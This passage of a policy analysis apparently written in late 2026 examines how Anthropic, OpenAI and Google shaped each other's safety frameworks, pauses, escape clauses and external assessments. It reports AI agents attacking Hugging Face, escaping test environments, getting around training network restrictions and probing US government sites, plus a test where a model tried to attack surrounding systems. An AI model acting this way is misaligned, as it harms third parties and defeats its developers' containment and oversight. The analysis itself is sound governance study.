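OpenAI's programme is narrower than Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

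Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Before choosing its assessors, OpenAI had published principles for them. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, one was that the company should have time to fix problems before anyone publishes them.

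Anthropic's arrangement also has serious limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. Under METR's earlier terms, the company could veto a review completely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) still wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under those terms, though Anthropic redacted nothing from it. Although METR had much more access under the newer arrangement, readers could see less of the evidence behind its conclusions.

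Gyges doubts that METR can act as a check at all. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. This is a fair objection to the comparison with banking, since a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. It does less to undermine METR's value as a source of information, because METR can disclose that Anthropic removed evidence and describe what kind.

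The other signatories of the accord will soon provide a comparison. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that all six companies agreed in early December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Google and Meta took part in METR's pilot, signed the accord and saw the same pledges that OpenAI did. If they embed evaluators too, shared pressure or METR's efforts will look more important. If they hire conventional auditors, that will suggest Anthropic's example mattered mainly to its closest rival.

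## Whether rivals delayed or restricted models

Costly restraint is the hardest kind of influence to fake, but there were few examples before 2026. When OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. By the end of November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each delayed or restricted a model.

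| Date in 2026 | What the company held back | For how long | Stated reason | Did its framework require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic: public access to Claude Mythos Preview | A safer version followed in June | The model's cyber abilities | Probably not |
| July | OpenAI: some training of its latest models | Two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face | Apparently not |
| August | OpenAI: Astra work that failed new security rules, and a large training run | The large run resumed on 28 August | A possible Critical rating, and the attack | In part |
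| 1 September | OpenAI: general access to Astra's strongest cyber abilities | No end date | The Critical rating | Yes, though OpenAI chose the form |
| 20 September | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | Until 1 October | An agent got past its network restrictions | Apparently not |
| 30 September | Google: public access to Gemini 4 Argon | "For now" | Safety concerns | Unclear |
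| 30 November | Anthropic: initial training of its next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment | No |

A company might hold back a model because the model reached a threshold in the company's own framework, because something went wrong in the company's systems, or because a rival had shown that restraint was workable. Only a delay caused by a threshold shows that a framework changed conduct. Anthropic could still have contributed to such a delay if it influenced the company's framework.

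### Anthropic's limits on Mythos

In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations for defensive security work and did not release it to the public. When a safer version came out in June, Dianne Penn, one of Anthropic's heads of product, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with the release.

The RSP probably did not require Anthropic to limit the model's release, since the May 2025 version had no threshold for cyber operations and the 2026 rewrite dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic appears to have judged this model too risky for general release regardless of the policy.

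Rivals could see that Anthropic had kept its strongest model from most customers. OpenAI put similar limits on Astra's cyber abilities in September, and Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon at the end of that month. The resemblance is only weak evidence that OpenAI or Google followed Anthropic. OpenAI had been strengthening its cyber safeguards since February, when it released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity, and limiting access to trusted defenders is a fairly obvious step for a company whose model can find unknown security flaws.

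### OpenAI's first pause came before the Astra finding

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI did not find out until a week later. OpenAI then stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems until it could make that work safer. It also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the attack.

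For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman had said by 30 July that the breach forced the company to pause training. OpenAI concluded only on the night of 6 August that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, so the threshold can't have caused the July pause.

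OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, as High under its Preparedness Framework. The attack happened during internal testing, where the framework's requirements were much lighter for High models than for Critical ones, so OpenAI's thresholds didn't cover this danger well.

### How the Critical threshold affected Astra

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every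 use of the model as an agent, including in training.

Axios reported that the framework required the slowdown. In *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*, Constantin (2026) also wrote that the steps followed the framework's rules, but she noted that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in the previous three weeks.

OpenAI may have done more than its framework required. The framework required the company to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI announced its new controls within a day of its finding, before it had formally rated Astra Critical, so on a literal reading it could have resumed development almost immediately. But a significant number of Astra tasks were still on hold on 18 August because OpenAI had not yet moved them to systems that met the new standard.

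*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites both the attack on Hugging Face and the evidence about Astra as causes. OpenAI's monitoring rules help separate the two. The company required monitoring whenever it used reinforcement learning and tools to train or test a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. From 7 August, it also required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. The attack best explains the general rule, because that rule covered models below the Critical threshold. The threshold explains the extra rule, which OpenAI added because Astra might be rated Critical.

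OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, and said that the wider security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It did not plan to bill customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

OpenAI told Axios that the measures were part of a broader tightening of standards as models improved, not simply a reaction to the breach. It had an interest in saying so, since planned changes look better than an emergency response. But it also admitted that it needed an approach that went beyond its current Preparedness Framework. This admission is more persuasive because it reflects badly on the framework.

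### Releasing a Critical model

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold. In tests led by experts, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running it.

OpenAI had used the delay to strengthen Astra's safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran both tests itself, on a model it wanted to sell.

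OpenAI judged the safeguards good enough for release, but initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. It planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned that its safeguards might also mistakenly interrupt ordinary customers' legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

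These access limits are the strongest evidence that the framework affected a product. They cover the abilities the threshold describes, and OpenAI announced them with the Critical rating. The attack on Hugging Face involved OpenAI's own agents, so by itself it gave the company less reason to restrict what customers could do. But a cautious company without a framework might still have restricted such a model, as Anthropic had apparently done with Mythos.

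Astra was on the market by 11 September, about five weeks after the first warning. OpenAI had not announced a release date before the slowdown, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that time was a delay.

### The September pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around the network restrictions in its training environment and reached an outside service. Monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI stopped training its latest models, evaluating them and running them with tools, but kept ChatGPT and its services for outside developers running as normal. The company decided to abandon the affected training run and start a new one.

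On 25 September, OpenAI announced a pause in training its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, placed the decision after that disclosure. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, which would mean it began before the disclosure drew bad publicity.

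A containment failure, rather than a new capability finding, prompted this pause. OpenAI had already rated Astra Critical and decided that its safeguards were sufficient for release, but it stopped training less than three weeks later. Condon reports that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as new problems emerged.

Three days after announcing the pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The proposal, prompted by a summer of incidents, would fill a gap in the if-then commitments by requiring developers to show that training was safe even if the model had not crossed a capability threshold.

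Government pressure is a weaker explanation for these pauses. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra. In September, President Trump said the US would not be "putting on brakes". Still, officials were developing a process for testing models before release and had briefed some companies on it in the week of the August announcement. OpenAI therefore had a reason to appear careful to its future examiners.

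### Google's restricted release

Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the general public on 30 September, as AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. By then Anthropic had limited Mythos, OpenAI had limited Astra, and OpenAI's training was on hold. Google could have been following either company, or it could have found similar dangers in a similarly powerful model. The reported reason, "safety concerns", is too broad to show which explanation is right.

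Rivals' restraint may also have had some influence on Google through the marginal-risk clause in its framework. When OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their best models, Google can less easily argue that releasing its own without restrictions would add little danger. The clause could therefore spread higher standards, although critics usually expect it to spread lower ones. The timing of the Argon release does not show that it raised standards in this case.

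### Anthropic's delay and how much time it buys

In August, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold, Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web. But by late September it had moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training after incidents involving its own models, 北京商报 reported. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company would use the time to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend.

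Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the pretraining delay, and the RSP no longer contained a commitment to pause. If he is right, neither an accident at Anthropic nor a threshold explains the delay. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), suggests another cause. He argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He wanted every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to them.

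A rival did influence Anthropic here, but more through its failure than its good example. OpenAI had also halted training twice before Anthropic announced its delay. If either company's restraint encouraged the other's, OpenAI's probably encouraged Anthropic's in this case.

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubted in September that Amodei would put safety ahead of the company's interests. He pointed out that Amodei was very concerned about the risks, but not enough to delay Anthropic's IPO. Anthropic went public in November and announced the pretraining delay later that month. This order fits Karpf's suspicion, although delaying a share sale would not by itself make a model safer.

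The effect on the wider race looks small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). This is probably because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, so the company can start in January with better methods and recover much of the lost time. Its rivals can also keep working.

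The estimate measures how much time the world gains and leaves out what Anthropic gives up. A company could lose sales and customers over a six-week delay that barely changes when dangerous models arrive. Even a short delay could make a model safer if staff use the time to fix real weaknesses. Lifland's group wants a much longer slowdown. It called Amodei's essay "a step in the right direction, but not far enough" and favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while the US tries to negotiate an international agreement.

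### What companies say about slowing down alone

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers at Google and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. A later copy of the statement has 1,386 signatories.

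The signatories wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said in a personal comment that no individual actor was willing to stop unilaterally. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the companies might be safer if they slowed together, but each fears losing ground if it slows alone. Anthropic had used much the same reasoning in its February rewrite.

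John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, thought the effort would work only internationally. Mowshowitz records in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic endorsed the statement as a company.

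Altman said in late July that companies might have to slow down to give society time to prepare. He later suggested a coordinated pause with rivals at a staff meeting, according to Siddiqui (11 September 2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. OpenAI was also short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive ChatGPT plan. A company short of computing power gives up less by pausing training, because it can use some of the capacity this frees to serve customers. The shortage followed heavy use of Astra, so it does not explain the July and August pauses.

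In his September plan, Amodei treated acting alone as only a first step. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators, but he thought that limiting the pace of development would require companies in democratic countries to coordinate, with government help where the law made that difficult. He also wanted democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman, in reply, backed shared standards and independent auditors but distinguished pacing development from stopping it.

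On 30 November, the same day as Anthropic's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also proposed an if-then commitment for the whole industry, under which developers would demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond successive capability thresholds. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the post, OpenAI said that its own pause had hurt its competitive position and that a company holding back alone can lose ground. The proposal does not specify the first threshold. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed it as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

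Both companies slowed down unilaterally in 2026, so Gao's remark is too strong if it includes short pauses. Their pauses lasted weeks and mostly affected training, while existing products stayed on sale. The pauses don't show whether a company would accept a delay long enough for a competitor to overtake it. The companies also benefit from saying that only coordination will work, because that claim excuses them from going further alone.

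Amodei still thinks that one company can get others to follow its example. In his November essay, he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also objects that Anthropic builds ever more powerful models to stay influential, which encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence too. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". A full account of Anthropic's influence on restraint would have to subtract that effect.

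### Whether frameworks or incidents did the work

Supporters of frameworks can cite how quickly OpenAI acted on Astra. The company had defined its Critical threshold long before it had a model that might cross it, so staff did not have to decide what counted as too dangerous with a valuable product waiting. They announced the problem the day after reaching their conclusion, and acted without proof that the model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky had seen thresholds at Anthropic put staff under pressure to find that a model was still safe, but that pressure did not prevent OpenAI's staff from reaching a finding that was expensive for the company.

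The case that incidents led companies to hold back is stronger for the pauses in training. OpenAI stopped training in July before it made any finding about Astra, and stopped again in September after it had decided that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. It described its framework as inadequate for the risks it was seeing. Anthropic delayed its next model although no rule required it to, and Amodei had cited OpenAI's accident as a reason for the industry to slow down.

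The two causes probably reinforced each other in August. The attack had made OpenAI's leaders more willing to stop, and the framework gave them a defined standard for deciding which work on Astra could continue, so it is hard to know whether OpenAI would have enforced the threshold as strictly without the attack. A better test would be a company that stops training a model solely because the model crossed a threshold, with no recent incident. No case from 2026 clearly fits, because OpenAI made its finding about Astra within weeks of the attack and Anthropic's November delay did not depend on a threshold.

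## Whether companies loosened commitments in response to each other

Companies can also lead each other to weaken their commitments. If one company sells a dangerous model with weak safeguards, rivals with stronger safeguards may lose customers, and they can argue that their own caution no longer protects anyone. If a company known for caution gives up a commitment, others can give up the same commitment with less embarrassment. In both cases, an escape clause makes it easier for a company to follow, because it can relax its safeguards without breaking its own rules.

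### How the escape clause developed

Escape clauses have existed since the frameworks began. METR included one in its September 2023 proposal because it worried that careful developers would slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. The clause let a developer keep scaling up its models if it believed its rivals' scaling posed unacceptable risks and had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But the developer would have to tell its employees, its board and governments that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was "no longer safe".

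The first RSP had a much narrower clause. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The clause's example was "a clearly bad actor" scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI could help to stop it.

Anthropic broadened the clause in October 2024, in a footnote to the second version. It could now lower its safeguards if a rival had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent protections. The rival no longer had to be malicious or close to causing a catastrophe. If Anthropic lowered its safeguards, it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

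Six months later, OpenAI added its own clause in the marginal risk section of its *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025). If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released a High or Critical model "without instituting comparable safeguards", it may lower its own requirements for that kind of risk. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge it, and OpenAI's safeguards must stay more protective than the rival's.

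This is stricter in some ways than Anthropic's clause at the time. Anthropic could act on a forecast, while OpenAI has to confirm something that has already happened. But rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a release's safeguards are good enough, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The three conditions do not apply to this ordinary review.

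OpenAI may have taken the idea of an escape clause from Anthropic. A footnote in the same framework acknowledges that OpenAI's paired reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel "Anthropic's updated RSP", so OpenAI's staff had read the version with the broader clause. The similar names alone could not establish that the paired reports came from Anthropic, but the footnote strengthens that case. However, OpenAI gives no source for the marginal-risk section, and it could have drawn on METR's version, which had been public since 2023.

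Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) has no separate escape clause, but it refers to rivals in several places. Google considers marginal risk when it releases a model. It can also accept weaker security for model weights than it recommends, for example if its protections "match or exceed the level of security applied to other models" with similar capabilities. Unlike OpenAI, it does not promise to announce such a decision or to keep its protections stronger than the rival's. Google also considers its security recommendations "of limited social utility" unless the whole field follows them. If every company used Google's security test, they could all pass it with weak security, since each would match the others.

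### Two companies with the same clause

Suppose companies A and B each promise to block 99% of dangerous biology requests, but each may lower that figure if it expects the other to release a similar model with weaker protection. A hears a false rumour that B is about to launch a model that blocks only 90%, so A lowers its own figure to 90%. B had planned to keep its promise, but it now has solid evidence that A's protection is weaker, so it does the same. Both companies have followed their policies, and ten times as many dangerous requests get through.

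OpenAI's conditions would have prevented this, because A would have had to confirm that a rival had released a less protected model, and there was none. If B really had launched at 90%, A could have lowered its protection to perhaps 91%. B could not then have used A as a reason to go lower, because A's protection would still have been better than B's.

The conditions work less well if a third company releases a similar model with almost no safeguards. A and B could then both lower their safeguards to just above that company's level, as long as each judged that its own change added little to the overall risk, even though the two changes together might add a lot.

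A matching clause can lead both companies to adopt better safeguards than they first promised. Suppose A and B each promise to make a serious effort to match any better safeguard the other introduces at a similar cost. A develops a filter that blocks 99.5% of dangerous requests and publishes enough for B to build one like it. B does so, then finds a cheap way to reach 99.8%, and A has to catch up. This happens only if B can see that A's filter works and can afford to build one. Protection against theft by a foreign state would probably not spread this way, because it is expensive and hard for outsiders to check.

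### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) contains provisions that could lead companies to either loosen or strengthen their commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by describing the RSP as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) drops that promise. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research.

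The table sets Anthropic's own plans beside its recommendations for every developer.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help with new types of chemical or biological weapons | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise governments on detection and response | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security close to RAND's Security Level 4 |
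| Sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets | Describe the models' abilities, behavior and monitoring in Risk Reports | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research, especially on AI itself | Complete ambitious security projects, monitor all critical AI development, and publish Risk Reports with outside review | A strong argument covering state-backed users, malicious insiders and the models' own goals |

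Security Level 4 is meant to stop state-backed attackers from stealing model weights. Anthropic had previously said that it would itself have to provide this kind of security in the future. It had also promised that, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, it would make a written case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic no longer commits to either but did not lower any safeguard already in place.

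They also point out that under its old policy, Anthropic began with strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not adopt similar ones. Now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. If two companies both followed the new approach, each could wait for the other to move first, even if both were willing to accept stronger safeguards.

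Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it at least matches their protection. The second promise doesn't apply if even one of those competitors is careless or secretive. Karnofsky expects these promises to do little good or harm, partly because Anthropic knows little about its rivals' safeguards.

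The matching clause is easier to trigger. Anthropic promises to make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and if Anthropic could introduce one at similar or lower cost. It does not promise to delay a model in the meantime.

Anthropic's Risk Reports are meant to make it harder for the company to take risks because of its rivals without saying so. The company will publish one every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that add significant risk. In each report, it must explain whether the models' benefits justify their risks. If Anthropic believes the industry is creating a high level of risk but continues partly because its own contribution is small, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors'. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public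 and encourage regulation. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic does not promise to stay safer than the rival it compares itself with.

The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed information that readers would need to judge its conclusions. Anthropic says it will work towards reviews in other cases.

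The last new element is a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The goals are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic will publicly grade its progress and try not to weaken a goal just because it cannot meet it. By April, Anthropic had met two of the goals by launching its experimental security projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards.

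### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Karnofsky defends the rewrite as a correction and says he is excited about it. He says METR's proposal always allowed for escape clauses and that a voluntary pause was never one of its core goals. In his view, a rigid promise about a fast-changing technology can commit a company to something that turns out bad for safety.

He thought the old policy was about to do this. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that the company's models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and the pause needed to put the higher safeguards in place might have lasted years. If Anthropic paused alone, he expected it to look alarmist while its rivals raised money and recruited staff more easily.

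Anthropic could have kept the old commitment until it needed to use the escape clause. Karnofsky leaned against this because he expected nobody to react when it did, and rivals to learn that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. He thought an openly explained revision would set a better example.

Critics accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise. One said Anthropic employees had claimed more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast. Another said people had made career decisions because of the commitment to pause. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression that the commitment was binding. He also thinks there is some truth in the complaints, but says he has seen few specifics about who promised what and who relied on it.

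The escape clause shows that the old commitment was conditional, but Anthropic didn't use it. The company relied instead on its general right to revise the policy, and wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others continued without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic had also put the promise in the first sentence of its policy and the exception in a footnote, so readers had good reason to give the promise more weight. The critics are right that Anthropic withdrew something it had led people to rely on. Karnofsky's case is stronger on the separate question of whether Anthropic should have kept the commitment anyway.

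Williams and Freund initially reacted badly to Anthropic's rewrite but became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic could keep the commitment and pause, keep it and then use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They had already doubted that the company would pause, and they preferred the last option because using the clause would have tempted Anthropic to understate the risk it was adding.

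They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a clear promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, while a Risk Report that admits to high risk will cause less alarm. They wanted more promises that don't depend on what rivals do, such as a minimum number of staff working on the Roadmap's goals. They also argue that if companies can't solve the problem alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

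Anthropic's main public reason for the rewrite was competition, but OpenAI's 2025 clause can't have started it, because Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, two months before OpenAI published its revision. The clause may have made the rewrite easier to approve a year later.

Rivals may also have influenced smaller changes. Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its policy in 2026 without explaining why. OpenAI had moved them out of its main categories ten months earlier, citing classified information and the difficulty of obtaining materials. Anthropic may have followed OpenAI, but OpenAI's reasons also applied to Anthropic, and Google kept these weapons in its framework.

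### GovAI's prediction nine months later

In March 2026, Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite "as an excuse to weaken their commitments", especially commitments to pause deployment. They hoped that rivals would adopt Risk Reports and Roadmaps instead. The worry would come true only if a company weakened a commitment after 24 February because of Anthropic. By early December, neither Google nor OpenAI had clearly weakened its framework. Anthropic had revised its own policy four more times, most recently in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

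| Date in 2026 | Revision | Direction | Stated reason or source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | RSP 3.1 | Mostly clarification | Readers' comments |
| 17 April | Google's FSF 3.1 | Tighter | Several sources, including Anthropic |
| 29 April | RSP 3.2 | Tighter oversight | No rival cited |
| 26 May | RSP 3.3 | Mixed | A better match with the threat |
| 28 May | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | An addition, with the Preparedness Framework still in force | New laws, and METR's proposal |
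| 8 July | RSP 3.4 | Mixed | Problems defining a threshold, and confidentiality |
| 18 August | OpenAI's planned rewrite | Stricter practice, with no new text yet | The attack on Hugging Face, and Astra |

Google's revision drew press coverage in September but dates from April. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+*, reports that it was still the newest version more than five months later. Google added "tracked capability levels", which call for proportionate safeguards before a model becomes capable of severe harm. It also recommended stronger security against insiders and non-state attackers for models that reach its weapons, cyber or manipulation thresholds.

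In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the security standard. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that jailbreaks were a likelier route to biological misuse. Google moved in the opposite direction on insiders, so it did not follow Anthropic in loosening this commitment.

An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the update an improvement but found the new governance section thin and outside accountability limited. Like Google's first framework, the new version cites Anthropic's policy in a footnote alongside several other sources. The citation shows that Google knew of the policy but doesn't connect any particular change to it. Google also published only seven weeks after Anthropic's rewrite, so it may have settled most of the text beforehand.

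It is harder to judge whether OpenAI's planned rewrite of its safety rules is a response to Anthropic, because the attack on Hugging Face gave OpenAI a good reason to change them anyway. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had underestimated what the escaped model could do and so had not been monitoring it.

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached Critical. Instead, it rated Astra Critical on 1 September under the existing framework. Later that month, OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new training safeguards, and it does not appear to have published a replacement for the Preparedness Framework since.

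OpenAI's plans resemble one part of Anthropic's rewrite, but the resemblance is weak evidence that OpenAI copied Anthropic. Anthropic replaced its lists of future safeguards with a request for strong arguments, and OpenAI now wants to build towards safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI took the term "safety case" from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and Google also requires safety cases for models that reach its critical levels.

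Rivals have mostly not adopted Risk Reports and Roadmaps, despite hopes that they would. Google's revision contains neither, and OpenAI does not appear to have adopted them. In November, however, OpenAI published an account of how it manages risk from research to release, including when its own staff use a model. It also let in outside assessors, which resembles Anthropic's plan for external review but followed a pledge Altman made in September. Even a close copy of a Risk Report would be ambiguous evidence of influence, because California and the European Union expect companies to report similar information, as Williams and Freund note.

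OpenAI has been more willing to credit METR. In its May compliance document, OpenAI says its approach draws on the proposal for responsible scaling policies "first introduced by METR".

### How Anthropic's own policy changed after the rewrite

Anthropic made its clearest move towards caution in April, when it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Earlier that month, it had clarified that it could still pause in situations the policy did not cover. The current text says that Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing in such situations, which leaves it free to decide either way, and it used that freedom in its November delay.

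The May revision changed the threshold for new types of chemical and biological weapons in two ways. It now covers weapons that could cause a catastrophe comparable to COVID-19, while the February version required damage far beyond that. But it may also require a more capable model, because the model must now be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, where before it only had to help a team significantly.

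In July, Anthropic made it harder for a model to cross the threshold for automated AI research. It decided that making progress twice as fast as it would be without AI tools would not count if other sources of progress had slowed enough to keep the overall pace steady. It reasoned that the steady trend might continue, and that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. A model still crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

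The change matters because the same threshold defines a "highly capable" model. Mandatory outside review and both of Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on that definition. Anthropic also stopped promising to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who have regular clearance. At least 200 employees will receive them, and the rest will see versions with a few redactions. However, Anthropic now has to disclose when it has redacted a public report. It did not cite a rival for any of these changes, so they look more like adjustments to its own rules than a response to competitors.

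The evidence so far counts against GovAI's worry, but only moderately. It covers only Google and OpenAI, and Meta or xAI may have weakened something when they revised their frameworks. Google and OpenAI also had less reason to use Anthropic as an excuse, because both could already take rivals' weaker safeguards into account. The incidents of 2026 and new legal requirements were also pushing them towards stricter rules, which could have hidden any pressure to loosen them.

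OpenAI's replacement framework will be a better test of Williams and Freund's claim. They will have been right after all if OpenAI drops either its commitment to halt development of Critical models or its conditions for relaxing safeguards, and gives the same reasons Anthropic gave.

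## How company frameworks shaped laws and standards

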